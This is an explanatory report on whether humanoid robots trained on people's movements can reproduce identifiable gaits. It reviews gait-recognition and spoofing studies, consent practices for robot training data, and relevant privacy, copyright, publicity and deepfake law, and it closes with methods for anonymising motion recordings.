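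Scores can depend heavily on the recogniser. BigGait named the right person in 87.5 per cent of AnimateAnyone's baseline videos, but SkeletonGait did so in only 14.1 per cent. AnimateAnyone kept the clothes and general look but lost much of the movement. Most of the models also made people too wide, which makes them harder to recognise by outline. The scores in the wild are weaker evidence about the animation models, because the recognisers did badly there on real video too. AnimateAnyone's off-pose scores with the three other recognisers may also be unreliable, since values as round as 20.0 suggest that they rest on few videos.

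The identity-transfer task separates appearance from movement by animating a picture of one person with another person's movements. In each cell below, the first number is how often the recogniser identified the person whose movements were used, and the second is how often it identified the person in the picture.

| Recogniser | AnimateAnyone | UniAnimate | MTVCrafter | MagicAnimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
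| BigGait | 0.2 / 86.1 | 0.4 / 72.2 | 0.2 / 73.7 | 0.6 / 61.0 |
| SkeletonGait++ | 0.6 / 23.3 | 2.3 / 20.1 | 0.4 / 32.0 | 9.4 / 9.1 |
| DeepGaitV2 | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.1 / 19.4 | 0.4 / 28.8 | 6.9 / 10.0 |
| SkeletonGait | 1.6 / 6.8 | 10.0 / 4.6 | 1.0 / 7.2 | 22.7 / 2.3 |

When AnimateAnyone combined a picture of one person with another person's movement, BigGait identified the person in the picture 86.1 per cent of the time. The figure was only 1.4 points higher in the baseline, which used the pictured person's own movement. DeAndres-Tame and colleagues conclude that colour-based gait recognisers rely mainly on appearance. A developer who used BigGait to check a generated video of the porter would therefore mostly be testing whether it reproduced his uniform and build.

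Three of the animation models also reproduced individual movement poorly. SkeletonGait, which recognises people from their joints alone and so does not need to see their clothes, identified 88 per cent of people in real video but rarely identified the person whose movement these models had copied. With MagicAnimate, it identified that person 22.7 per cent of the time, far above the 0.4 per cent expected from guessing among 250 people. The researchers call this true transfer of motion, but some of it may be body shape, because the surface map that guides MagicAnimate also carries the proportions of the person who moved.

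### Fake walks that recognisers accept

A model built to imitate specific people did much better. In *CTrGAN*, Mahpod, Gaash and colleagues (2022) generated videos of people walking and measured how often three gait recognisers identified the walker as the person being imitated. With one rendering program, they did so in 84.7, 56.7 and 68.1 per cent of cases. Without CTrGAN, the figures were 3.9, 3.6 and 4.2 per cent, close to the 5 per cent expected from guessing among the dataset's 20 people. With a second rendering program, the figures for CTrGAN were 18.9, 62.8 and 36.4 per cent.

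Several differences could explain the gap between this result and the later study's. CTrGAN was trained on video of the people it imitated, while the four animation models were used on people they had not been trained on. The recognisers had to choose among only 20 people and already had data on all of them. At least one recogniser works from outlines, so a copied body shape may have helped produce a match. The comparison still suggests that the failures of general-purpose models should not reassure developers if someone has enough footage of one person to train on.

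Mahpod and colleagues also built a detector, which distinguished real videos from generated ones with 96.2 per cent accuracy for people who were not in its training data. It relies on image flaws learned from this model's output, so it may miss videos from other generators. It would not help with a robot, which produces no fake image.

A fake can also fool a recogniser when it contains very little of the target's own movement. In *An Experimental Consideration on Gait Spoofing*, Hirose, Nakamura and colleagues (2023) generated walking outlines from a single photograph of the target. A recogniser identified the outlines as the target 69 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent after further processing. A photograph shows build and posture but not rhythm or stride, so body shape probably explains much of this result.

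Phone sensors avoid that problem because they record acceleration and rotation but not appearance. In *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication*, Kumar, Isik and Mohan (2023) tested systems that unlock a phone by its owner's walk. They tried 178 walking patterns from nine people against models of 55 phone owners. The false accept rate, which is the share of an impostor's samples that the system accepts as the owner's, rose from an average of 6 per cent to 59 per cent, though another passage in the paper gives 32 to 40 per cent. These are worst-case figures because they count only the most successful pattern against each owner. Eleven of the 55 owners were unaffected when the system used only the accelerometer, and 18 were unaffected when it combined four sensors.

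Some of the nine people happened to walk, in one of their patterns, in a way that the system could not tell from the owner's, though none was copying a particular owner. Sharing the owner's physical characteristics gave them no clear advantage. Deliberate imitation has often been less successful. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which trained mime artists studied their targets and received live feedback, but the best attempt reached only half the score needed to pass.

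### How much of a gait retargeting can carry

Retargeting, which adapts a recorded movement to a different body, limits how much of a person's way of moving a robot can reproduce. *Why Cross-Skeleton Retargeting Is Non-Identifiable* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some ways of learning retargeting can't determine how a particular clip should look on another body, because different answers fit the training data equally well.

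A system that learns without matched pairs of human and robot clips turns each body's movements into a hidden code, and training may require only that the codes for different bodies have the same overall distribution. Suppose the code has two numbers, which stand for stride length and arm swing. A system that swaps them on the way from human to robot would turn a person's long stride into a wide arm swing. Let E turn a human clip x into its code, D turn a code into robot movement, and g swap the two numbers. If the two numbers are distributed alike, D(E(x)) and D(g(E(x))) have the same training loss, so nothing in the training favours the correct one.

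Another problem arises when the system learns from pairs that match only by action, so that a clip of the porter walking goes with any clip of the robot walking. If training minimises squared error, the best prediction is the average of the n robot clips y_i for that action:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ y_i

The human clip x does not appear on the right-hand side, so if the robot clips have strides of 40, 50 and 60 centimetres, everyone gets a stride of 50 centimetres.

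To test how much of a clip is kept in retargeting, Li and colleagues measure how much each pair of human clips of the same action differs. They do the same for the robot versions and calculate the correlation between the two sets of differences. A score near 1 means that the pairs that differed most before retargeting still differ most afterwards, and a score near 0 means that this pattern is lost. They tested 355 clips on the G1 and also scored whether the action was recognisable, where 0.5 is chance, and how much of the original variation remained.

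| Source of the robot's movement | Correlation | Recognisable action | Variation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clip's true retargeted version | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| A random robot clip of the same action | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| A model trained without pairs | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| A model trained on random same-action pairs | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| A model trained on true pairs | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.52 |

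The random clip showed the right action as clearly as the true version did, even though it contained nothing from the person's clip. This is a reason to be cautious about treating an "instantly recognizable" result as evidence that a model has reproduced a person's movements.

Despite these results, a robot could still reproduce someone's gait. ASAP fits each human clip directly to the robot's body, so neither problem applies to it. The true retargeted clips in the table, which came from a conversion tool, preserved the pattern of differences almost perfectly, though the differences were about half their original size. On six other sets of human-to-robot pairs, each for a different humanoid, models trained on true pairs scored between 0.77 and 0.99.

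However, the measure compares clips rather than people, so a high correlation could come largely from differences in speed between walks, even if the traits that identify the walker become less distinct. The scores also describe the movement before a physical robot attempts it, and the attempt adds the tracking errors that Gao and colleagues measured.

### Testing a robot directly

None of these studies had one robot copy several people's walks and checked whether a recogniser, or someone who knew the people, could tell whose walk it was copying. Such a test may exist elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues suggest that their technique could train robots to mimic people, but they tested only humans.

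Some of the material for a test is already available. Liao and colleagues used the LAFAN1 motion dataset, whose file names identify performers by number, and their robot reproduced walking from parts of several performers' recordings. They did not check whether the performers could still be told apart in the robot's movements.

A robot would allow a cleaner test than video because its body stays the same whoever it copies. The recogniser couldn't use clothes or build, so it would have to identify people from the movement. The engineer would still need to record everyone walking the same route at the same speed, or the recogniser might identify people by their route or pace.

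She would then retarget all the recordings with the same settings and use recordings from different days for training and testing. A recogniser trained only on humans might fail because its training data included no robots, so its failure would not be evidence that the porter's privacy was protected. Running the test on the original joint data, the retargeted movement and the robot's measured movement would show at which stage identifying information was lost. Suppose rank-1 accuracy among 20 people fell from 90 per cent to 60 and then to 30. The robot's movement would have lost most of what identified them, but the recogniser would still be correct six times as often as expected by chance.

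Whether people can recognize the porters from the robot's walk needs a separate test. The engineer could show hospital staff the robot imitating recorded walks of the four night porters, in random order, and ask them to name the porter each time. Near-chance results on both tests would be reassuring for this robot and these porters, but she would have to repeat the tests for a robot with more joints or a policy that tracks the recordings more closely.

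## Obtaining permission to learn from a person's movements

Before recording a porter's movements, a hospital might ask him to sign a form that reads, "I agree to be filmed for research." His signature permits the filming, but it doesn't clearly permit using the recording to train a robot in another city to walk like him, or selling it to a company he has never heard of.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets the person withdraw it at any time. This stricter standard is useful even outside Europe.

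### What the porter needs to know

A purpose is specific enough if the porter could accept it and still refuse others. "Training AI" is too vague, because it could mean a robot that carries trays, a robot that takes over his job, or a camera system that picks him out of a crowd by his walk. Before agreeing or naming a price, many people would want to know whether the aim is to automate their work.

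Recordings are also useful long after the original project ends. The game company Ubisoft released LAFAN1 for research on character animation, and robotics researchers later used it to make a humanoid walk. Someone who agrees to animate a game character has not obviously agreed to help train a robot. A developer can ask permission for each use separately. *MotionPersona* (2025), a project on animating characters with different bodies and styles, recorded 48 performers, 44 of whom agreed to have their "persona" annotated. It used movements only from those 44 and only the body shapes of the other four.

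The porter's recording can be resold through several companies before anyone uses it for training. An AFP report in Dawn described Qanat Consulting Services, an Indian subcontractor that supplies recordings to about a dozen larger data firms. Some of its 2,000 contributors wear motion sensors on their wrists, hands and legs as they work. Shao (2026) reported in *In the Race for Robot Training Data* that the customers of Memories.ai, a startup that pays gig workers to film themselves, include three leading AI laboratories. The porter should know which companies, or at least what kinds of company, will receive his recording and whether they may resell it.

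He also needs to know whether the robot will keep his way of moving. An engineer might average it away, leave it in because removing it is extra work, or preserve it on purpose. Permission to use a recording leaves unclear which of these he has accepted and whether the company may use his name to advertise the robot.

Finally, "you can withdraw" could mean that the hospital will stop filming him, delete his recordings, or retrain the robot without them. The consent form for the *HABIT* dataset is unusually clear about what happens when someone withdraws. If a participant withdraws before release, the researchers delete the video and everything derived from it, including backups. After release, they remove the recordings from the copies they control within fourteen business days and stop using them in their own training, but they warn that they cannot recall copies others have downloaded.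 The published terms do not commit the researchers to retraining policies that have already learned from the recordings.

### One copied porter and the people around him

A mimetic model learns from one person's data to simulate that person in new situations. In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) identified the people with a stake in such a model. The target is the person modelled, the creator builds the model, the operator uses it, and an interactor is anyone who deals with it or watches it.

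Suppose a robotics company trains a model on a year of a hospital porter's shifts because he is very good at his job. He rarely spills anything and can get past an anxious visitor without alarming them. The porter is the target and the company is the creator. A second hospital leases a robot that runs the model and becomes the operator. Its patients, visitors and staff are the interactors.

The porter's hospital then rents one of the robots to cover his days off and later keeps it full time. McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe the same progression with a popular tutor, whose employer first uses a model of her when she is ill and then wonders whether it still needs her. They point out that ordinary automation replaces a generic worker with a generic machine, whereas this kind of replacement is valuable because of the qualities of the person it copies. That arguably gives the porter a better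 claim to payment than a worker who loses his job to a standard trolley robot.

At the second hospital, the robot cuts in front of a wheelchair. A nurse who used to work with the porter recognises his walk and assumes that he behaves the same way. McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that this kind of damage can grow as models become more accurate, because people then blame a model's mistakes on the person it copies rather than on the machine.

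The second hospital decides where the leased robot goes and can switch it off, but it may not know whose behaviour the robot copies. If the porter's agreement binds only the robotics company, he has no obvious way to make the hospital act.

People can also use a model of someone to prepare for meeting them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give the examples of a chess player, a job applicant and someone going on a first date, each practising on a model of the other party. Someone who wanted to get into the hospital's drug store could try different stories on a simulated porter until one worked, then use it on the real porter. McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that such uses may need consent even if the model learned only from public data, because it can generalise from that data better than a human observer could.

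The paper's argument is based on scenarios, and it does not measure how often any of these harms occur. The paper's definition also leaves out many robots, including two in which the nurse could still recognise the porter. A robot that replays one recording of his walk is closer to a deepfake, which presents fixed behaviour and cannot respond to a new situation. A delivery robot that picks up his short left step by accident is excluded because nobody designed it to simulate him.

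*Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025) later closed part of this gap by including models that imitate someone from examples supplied at the time of use, without having trained on that person. This matters for motion tracking because KinTwin could copy patients it had never trained on. Bukingolts also adds the "proxy figure", which stands for the characteristics of one or more people, much as an animation studio's style represents many artists. A robot trained on fifty porters from one hospital might qualify if people could recognise the hospital's way of working. But none of his ten types of system has a body, and all of them produce text, images, sound or video.

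### How much control the porter has

A single signature can cover several separate decisions. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI systems intended to imitate people, lists five things that the person being imitated might control. A hospital could ask the porter about each one separately.

| What the target may control | Question for the porter |
|---|---|
| Whether anyone simulates him | May we build a robot that behaves like you? |
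| What they simulate | May it copy your route choices, your walk, or both? |
| How they develop it | May we use last year's security footage as well as new recordings? |
| What they use it for | May it work in other hospitals, or appear in advertisements? |
| Who can interact with it | May the public use it, or only trained staff? |

They also distinguish five degrees of control: none, being consulted, being included throughout, controlling some decisions, and ownership. Signing the hospital's one-line form leaves the porter close to the bottom of that scale. If the hospital asked for his views on the finished robot and then did as it liked, it would have consulted him. If he could veto a new use, he would control that decision.

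Olteanu and colleagues sort the replacement of people by its purpose. A robot might relieve a hospital porter of carrying infectious waste, substitute for him on a task he chooses to hand over, or displace him to save money. The same machine could do all three, so he cannot tell which he is agreeing to unless the hospital tells him its plans.

The framework sets out choices without ranking them. Like the 2022 paper, it focuses on what developers intend, so it still handles accidental copying poorly. A developer can address this by promising to test the finished robot for a recognisable gait and tell the porter the result.

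### How companies obtain permission now

Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, for $90 a month. When a reporter met her for NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), she was wearing a camera at work for the third time. She learned from the reporter that the footage would train robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. NPR found that some workers sign up for hourly pay, but many others appear to be in her position.

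By her account, the recording fails every part of the standard. She could not consider the purpose of the footage, its resale or the use of her likeness because she did not know it had anything to do with robots. Her cooperation is also poor evidence that she agreed, since she says she was told to wear the camera and packing is the only job she knows.

Market vendors in Bengaluru knew more about how their footage would be used. In The News Minute's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, they say representatives of Instawork, an American staffing company, told them it would train robots. Several had also heard that the robots might eventually do their kind of work. One of them, a tailor called Sushmitha, said this "doesn't feel okay" but that she was being paid.

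The vendors had nothing in writing. Their pay started at 300 rupees an hour and fell to 200 for most of them within days, without warning. Instawork told The News Minute that contributors review the rate before accepting work and can withdraw and ask for deletion. None of the vendors interviewed knew about the deletion process.

Clifton Rosario, a trade union leader, told The News Minute that poverty can make such an agreement illegitimate even when the worker says yes. He cited a 1982 Supreme Court judgment that treats economic circumstances as a possible source of forced labour. But using that argument to rule out all paid recording would take away income that Sushmitha had decided she wanted. The argument is more persuasive as a reason to require written terms and a stable rate, and to ensure that nobody loses work by refusing.

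Other companies pay people to film themselves at home. MIT Technology Review described this work in April 2026, and *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes men and women recording household chores. These people know they are filming, and it is easier to stop when they are alone with the camera. But a camera worn in a kitchen can also record children and visitors, who have no agreement with the company.

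Consent practices vary widely across public datasets, even when everyone recorded has agreed to something. For *RoboCap-10k* (2026), employees in 11 countries wore a camera cap during their normal shifts. They signed consent forms and received extra pay, and the project prohibits using the footage to judge their performance. This rule matters because workers who expect their boss to watch may feel unable to refuse or to work normally.

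HABIT's participants are also employees, which makes it harder to establish that they chose freely. Its researchers put in writing that refusing would not affect anyone's job and gave participants an ethics contact outside their line of management. These safeguards were manageable with about ten participants at one institution, but would be much harder for a company recruiting thousands of people through subcontractors.

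*HubEgo-100K* (2026) has 12,227 contributors, who filmed their work with phones strapped to their heads. Each agreed that the recordings "may be used to train and evaluate AI and robotics systems". This tells contributors about the use in robotics, but the permission is very broad. Hub Labs, the company behind the dataset, lets anyone use the recordings for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they give credit. The company's published answers about data collection do not mention a way for contributors to withdraw.

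The contributors may not realise how much they revealed. Each phone recorded acceleration and rotation about 100 times a second or more, and a permanent code links all of one person's recordings. The median contributor supplied 21.3 minutes of recordings, about four times as much as the Beat Saber recogniser had for each player. However, ordinary work varies more than a game, so people may be harder to recognise from it.

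*EgoTools* (2026), a set of first-person videos of tool use, reports that participants were told the material might be released publicly and could ask to be excluded before then. It also reports that the project had no formal ethics review. Setting a deadline for exclusion is reasonable if participants know the date, because deletion achieves much less once strangers have copies.

Signed forms are impractical when a robot films everyone who walks past. For *HUI360* (2026), researchers with ethics committee approval emailed the people who worked in the building and put up posters near the robot. Anyone could ask to be removed, and the researchers used facial recognition to find those people in the footage and checked the matches by hand. Removing someone from an unlabelled dataset can therefore mean identifying them first, and the notice should explain that. Telling passers-by about the filming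 and letting them opt out is also weaker than asking for their agreement.

Indian data protection law currently gives workers little protection. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires free, specific and informed consent, but rules published in November 2025 delayed its main duties until May 2027. The Act also lets employers process some data for employment purposes without consent, and companies may disagree about whether training a robot counts as one. In DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026), factory workers said they were worried about weak legal protection, surveillance and job losses.

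### Is a person's gait biometric data?

The GDPR's rules on recorded movement depend on what someone does with the recording. Article 4 defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms a person's unique identification. Gait is a behavioural characteristic, so joint angles extracted from a video could qualify if they are distinctive enough to identify the person. Article 9 restricts the processing of biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely.

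Training a robot to carry trays does not have that purpose, so Article 9's biometric rule probably would not apply. If someone could reasonably link the recording to the porter, it would still be ordinary personal data, and the hospital would need a legal basis under Article 6 to use it. Consent is one option, but European regulators doubt that employees are usually free to refuse their employer. The hospital might instead rely on its "legitimate interests", which it would have to weigh against the porter's. He would then have a right to object, but the hospital should not tell him that the decision is his.

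Testing whether a gait recogniser can identify the porter from the robot's walk probably does fall under Article 9, because the purpose is to identify him. The hospital should therefore ask for his explicit consent to the test at the start. The same applies to using facial recognition to carry out a withdrawal of consent.

Article 9 sets no such condition about purpose for health data, so it may apply if the recording reveals the porter's bad hip, even though the engineer is interested only in the trays. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that data can count as sensitive when it reveals protected information indirectly. It is less clear how obvious a limp has to be for the recording to count as health data.

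Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has also banned systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, among other characteristics. Its introductory text lists gait among the features that biometric systems can recognise, so a company would need legal advice before sorting its demonstrators by ethnicity from the way they walk. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

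Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is one of the strongest biometric laws in the United States, but it does not list gait. It covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. To collect these, a company needs a written release that states the purpose and duration, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The Act does not cover the porter's joint angles, but it could cover software that maps his face to find him in the footage, and perhaps software that fits a detailed 3D model to his hands, if the result could identify him. HubEgo-100K's documentation suggests fitting such hand models.

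California's privacy law counts "gait patterns or rhythms" as biometric information if they contain identifying information. Its extra protections for sensitive data apply when a business processes biometric information to identify someone. The law mostly gives people rights after their data is collected, such as the right to have it deleted or to stop its sale, and generally does not require a business to get adults' permission first. It covers only larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data.

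### Does anyone own a movement?

Copyright protects choreography but not ordinary movement. The US Copyright Office refuses to register everyday motor activities, social dance steps and simple routines, and its guidance lists athletic victory gestures as an example of movements too simple to protect. A porter therefore has no copyright in his walk, and Cristiano Ronaldo probably has none in his goal celebration.

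Copying part of a longer dance can lead to a copyright claim. Choreographer Kyle Hanagami sued Epic Games, alleging that an animated dance in its video game Fortnite copied a short sequence from his five-minute routine. A district court dismissed the case after treating the sequence as a handful of poses. In *Hanagami v. Epic Games* (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states revived his claim, holding that courts must also consider how a choreographer selects and arranges elements such as timing, transitions and repetition. It did not decide whether Epic had infringed.

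This reasoning applies well to a motion tracking policy because it reproduces timing and transitions as well as poses. Under US copyright law, performing a work also includes dancing it "by means of any device or process", so a robot that danced protected choreography in public could infringe copyright.

Copyright often belongs to someone other than the demonstrator. A choreographer may own the dance and a studio may own the recording, while the dancer who wore the motion-capture suit owns neither. A robotics company could therefore get permission from every copyright holder without getting it from the person whose movements it copied.

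### Can a robot be someone's likeness?

Many American states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people stop others from exploiting their identity commercially. Two Californian cases applied this right to robots decades ago.

Samsung ran an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game-show board. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), an appeals court held that the robot was not a "likeness" of the presenter Vanna White under California's statute, but that she could still sue under the state's broader common-law right protecting identity. In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), two actors from the TV series *Cheers* sued over animatronic figures in airport bars. The same court held that a jury should decide whether the figures looked enough like them.

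Viewers recognised White from her costume and the set, and the actors' claim was about physical resemblance, so neither case depended on how the robot moved. Both rulings still show that a likeness can be a physical machine and that a machine can evoke someone without accurately copying their face.

In *Pellegrino v. Epic Games* (2020), Leo Pellegrino, a saxophonist with a distinctive way of dancing as he plays, claimed that Fortnite had copied his signature move. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed his right-of-publicity claim because players could give the move to characters who otherwise looked and behaved nothing like him. But it let him continue with a claim that the game falsely suggested he had endorsed it.

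A humanoid that performs Ronaldo's celebration at an amusement park would be easier to challenge legally than Fortnite's characters if its operator also put his shirt number on it or used his name. The porter's claim would be harder to prove. California's statute protects people who are not famous, with minimum damages of $750, but he would have to show that others could identify him from the robot and that the company used his likeness in a product or to sell one. If hospital staff recognized him in the recognition test, that would be useful evidence that he is identifiable.

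### What video game performers negotiated

Motion-capture performers have gone further through collective bargaining. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, struck against major video game companies from July 2024 to June 2025, largely over AI. A central dispute was whether AI protections would cover movement. Performers objected that earlier proposals would have left out people whose motion animates a creature that neither looks nor sounds like them.

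Members ratified a new agreement in July 2025 that requires companies to disclose their plans and obtain consent before using AI to make a digital replica of a performer. It also lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. This right is unusual because it makes consent ongoing, whereas consent under the hospital's form is settled at signing.

The agreement binds only the game companies that signed it and protects only performers working under it. It does not bind a robotics company that buys old motion-capture files, or a factory in Karur. Performers should also check how their contract defines a replica, because a definition based on voice or recognisable appearance could exclude a gait that a studio has transferred to a dragon or a robot.

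### Do deepfake laws reach a robot?

Legislators wrote the newest rules on imitation with fake video and audio in mind. A robot walking down a corridor is neither.

| Rule | What it covers | A robot that copies the porter's walk | A realistic fake video of the porter | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI-made or altered images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic | Not covered | Whoever deploys the system must disclose that it is fake | Law, with these duties set to apply from 2 August 2026 |
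| Danish likeness bill | Sharing lifelike digital copies of a person's appearance and voice | Probably not covered | Sharing it requires consent | Introduced in October 2026 |
| US NO FAKES bill | Highly realistic electronic replicas of a person's voice or visual likeness | Not covered | Use requires authorisation | Bill, reintroduced in April 2025 |

Even if the AI Act's deepfake rule covered robots, it would do little to ensure that the porter consented, because it requires disclosure to the audience rather than permission from the person copied. A genuine video of the robot is not a deepfake either, since it accurately shows a machine walking.

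Denmark's proposal is closer to what the porter needs. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) describes a ban on copying and sharing lifelike digital representations of someone's voice and "overall appearance". A lawyer might argue that the porter's appearance includes the way he moves, which could help against an animated double on a screen. But a physical robot is hard to describe as a digital representation, and the proposal seems aimed at online platforms. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that it is meant to make technology companies remove illegal deepfakes quickly.

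The legal status of Denmark's deepfake bill needs checking before anyone relies on it. In October, parliament had not yet approved it, and the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the new year. On 7 December, Olson (2026) called it a law in the headline *Denmark's unique deepfake law*, but that does not confirm that parliament has passed it.

The NO FAKES bill would create a national right over digital replicas in the United States, where protection currently varies by state. Bukingolts cites one state law, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for requiring consent to voice cloning. The bill would cover only replicas in a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission, so it would not cover a robot's physical movement. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

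### Writing the missing protection into a contract

No statute is aimed at copied movement, so the porter's best protection may be the agreement he signs. It should cover the trained policy as well as the recording, because a company could delete every video and keep a robot that walks like him. It should also state whether the robot may keep a gait recognisable as his, who may use the policy and where, whether he receives anything when the policy goes to another hospital, and what happens to it if he withdraws.

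The terms for withdrawing consent need the most careful wording. European regulators said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so a right to erasure might in some cases apply to the robot's trained policy. A company that cannot retrain its robot should tell the porter before he signs. It could still offer to leave his recordings out of the next version and to stop selling the current version after a fixed date.

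A contract binds only the parties to it, so the company has to put the same limits into its agreements with every buyer. It can't do this with an open licence such as Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which HABIT and HubEgo-100K both use. That licence lets anyone reuse the material with credit, and the publisher cannot revoke it for people who follow its terms. But it expressly does not grant publicity, privacy or similar personal rights, so someone the publisher allows to copy a worker's recording may still lack her permission to build a robot that moves like her.

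## Protecting demonstrators when data and policies are shared

Once strangers have copied a recording, the hospital can't get it back, even with a contract, so it has to protect the porter mostly before it shares anything. It can record less of him, transform the recording, limit how much the policy retains about him during training, and restrict who gets the data and the policy. If he withdraws later, the hospital can try to remove what the policy learned from him.

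Researchers have tested removal on robot policies, including policies for a real robot arm. The evidence on transforming recordings is less direct, because the anonymisation studies described here tested whether software could still recognise the person and the action. None of them trained a robot on the transformed recordings.

### Recording less

A delivery robot on wheels doesn't need the porter's hip and knee angles, so the hospital could record the path of the tray and leave out his legs. Nobody could then leak or misuse data about his leg movements, but the hospital couldn't use the recording later for a robot that walks.

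Removing part of a movement recording may not stop the rest from identifying the demonstrator. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, tried to identify 500 Beat Saber players from 30 seconds of movement. With all 21 measurements of the head and hands, their model was right 98.1 per cent of the time. With only the rotation of the left hand, it was right 92.8 per cent of the time, and with a single number per frame for how far that hand had turned, 84.2 per cent. A random guess would be right 0.2 per cent of the time. The model had learned from 200 minutes of movement per player. That is a lot of data for a game, but a demonstrator in a motion-capture suit could record more in one shift.

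Blurring faces does not stop gait recognisers that work from a walker's outline. In *GaitProtector*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three such recognisers on outlines from CASIA-B, a standard set of walking videos, and the recognisers identified the right person in 86 to 90 per cent of cases. Blurring is still worth doing because it stops face recognition and makes the porter harder for a casual viewer to recognise, but it does not hide his build, stride or rhythm.

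Demonstrators can also disguise their movement before any sensor records it, for example by wearing different shoes. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that only this kind of protection works against the maker of the recording device. But it works poorly for imitation learning, because the robot would learn the disguised walk.

### How an anonymiser learns to hide someone

The simplest transformation is to add random noise. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Carr, Che and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres to joint positions. Identification fell from 75.4 to 21.8 per cent, but recognition of the action fell from 89.1 to 7.3 per cent. Ibragimov and Ragan note that smoothing can also distort movements, making quick ones look slow or late.

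Trained anonymisers try to change the features that identify someone and leave the action alone. A typical one learns as follows.

1. Engineers train one classifier to name the action in a recording and another to name the person.
2. A neural network, the anonymiser, adds a small correction to the joint positions in each frame.
3. Both classifiers examine the altered recording, and training adjusts the anonymiser to reduce L = L_action − α·L_identity. The two terms on the right are the classifiers' errors, and α sets how much privacy counts.
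4. The identity classifier trains again on the altered recordings, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the identity classifier gives the right name a probability of 0.9, an error of about 0.1. If the anonymiser lowers that probability to 0.025, the error rises to 3.7. With α = 1, the change is worth making if the action classifier's error rises by less than 3.6. Designers usually add terms that keep the altered movement close to the original.

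Moon and colleagues used this approach in *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* (2021). Before protection, their classifiers identified the person 80 per cent of the time and their gender 87 per cent of the time. Their simplest anonymiser adjusts each frame separately, so it can't account for rhythm. MIRAGE also uses earlier frames.

*Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (Carr, Xu and Lu, 2024) uses retargeting instead. One network turns a recording into a code for the action, and another turns it into a code for the person, including body size and way of moving. Training uses classifiers to remove identifying information from the action code. To protect the porter, the system combines his action code with a stand-in's person code to generate a new movement.

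Deep motion masking, the method of Nair and colleagues, gives its anonymiser 32 random numbers along with the movement. The anonymiser is trained to preserve the action but make it look like a different player's whenever the random numbers change. If the hospital drew new numbers for each session, the porter would look like a different invented person each time.

### What the privacy costs

Carr and colleagues compared several methods on skeleton recordings of 40 people, so a random guess would identify the right person 2.5 per cent of the time. In the table, an "existing" classifier was trained only on unaltered recordings, while a "retrained" one was trained on the anonymiser's output. DisentangledTMR is a later retargeting system from the same group. All figures except those in the last column are percentages.

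| Method | Action, existing | Person, existing | Action, retrained | Person, retrained | Average joint shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 89.1 | 75.4 | 89.1 | 75.4 | none |
| Frame-by-frame correction (Moon and colleagues) | 88.7 | 44.3 | 88.7 | 69.4 | 8.7 cm |
| Retargeting from 2024 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 19.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 cm |
| DisentangledTMR | 75.8 | 22.1 | 55.4 | 12.2 | 21.1 cm |
| MIRAGE | 37.0 | 10.4 | 83.9 | 43.4 | 20.9 cm |

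MIRAGE seems to hide people well from an existing recogniser. But someone who has the anonymiser and some named recordings can anonymise those recordings and train a recogniser on the output. That raised the identification rate from 10.4 to 43.4 per cent, and the strongest recogniser reached 49.3 per cent. Frame-by-frame correction preserved nearly all of the action but gave little protection against a retrained recogniser. The 2024 retargeting method hid people better, largely because it also made the action unrecognisable. Carr and colleagues built most of these systems and retrained Moon and colleagues' method with some changes, so an independent comparison would be useful.

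The last column matters most for robots. Software may still recognise "carrying a tray" after the joints in the data have been shifted by 21 centimetres, but a robot that copied the altered movement might drop the glasses on the tray.

Averages can also hide a person who remains exposed. Against existing recognisers, MIRAGE left the typical person identifiable in no more than 2.2 per cent of clips, but one recogniser still identified one person in 43.9 per cent of clips.

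Deep motion masking protected privacy better. Three recognisers correctly identified players from a group of 1,000 Beat Saber players 90 to 97 per cent of the time. Masking cut this to between 0.1 and 3.7 per cent, even when the recognisers were trained on masked movement. However, Nair and colleagues gave each recogniser only one masked session per player, and did not test the harder case of an attacker who masks named recordings many times with different random numbers.

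Masking changed players' scores by only 0.7 per cent on average, but it moved their cuts by about 6.5 centimetres and changed the angle of their swings by 4 to 5 degrees. Nair and colleagues warn that such errors may be intolerable when people operate equipment remotely, so masking may not suit teleoperated demonstrations.

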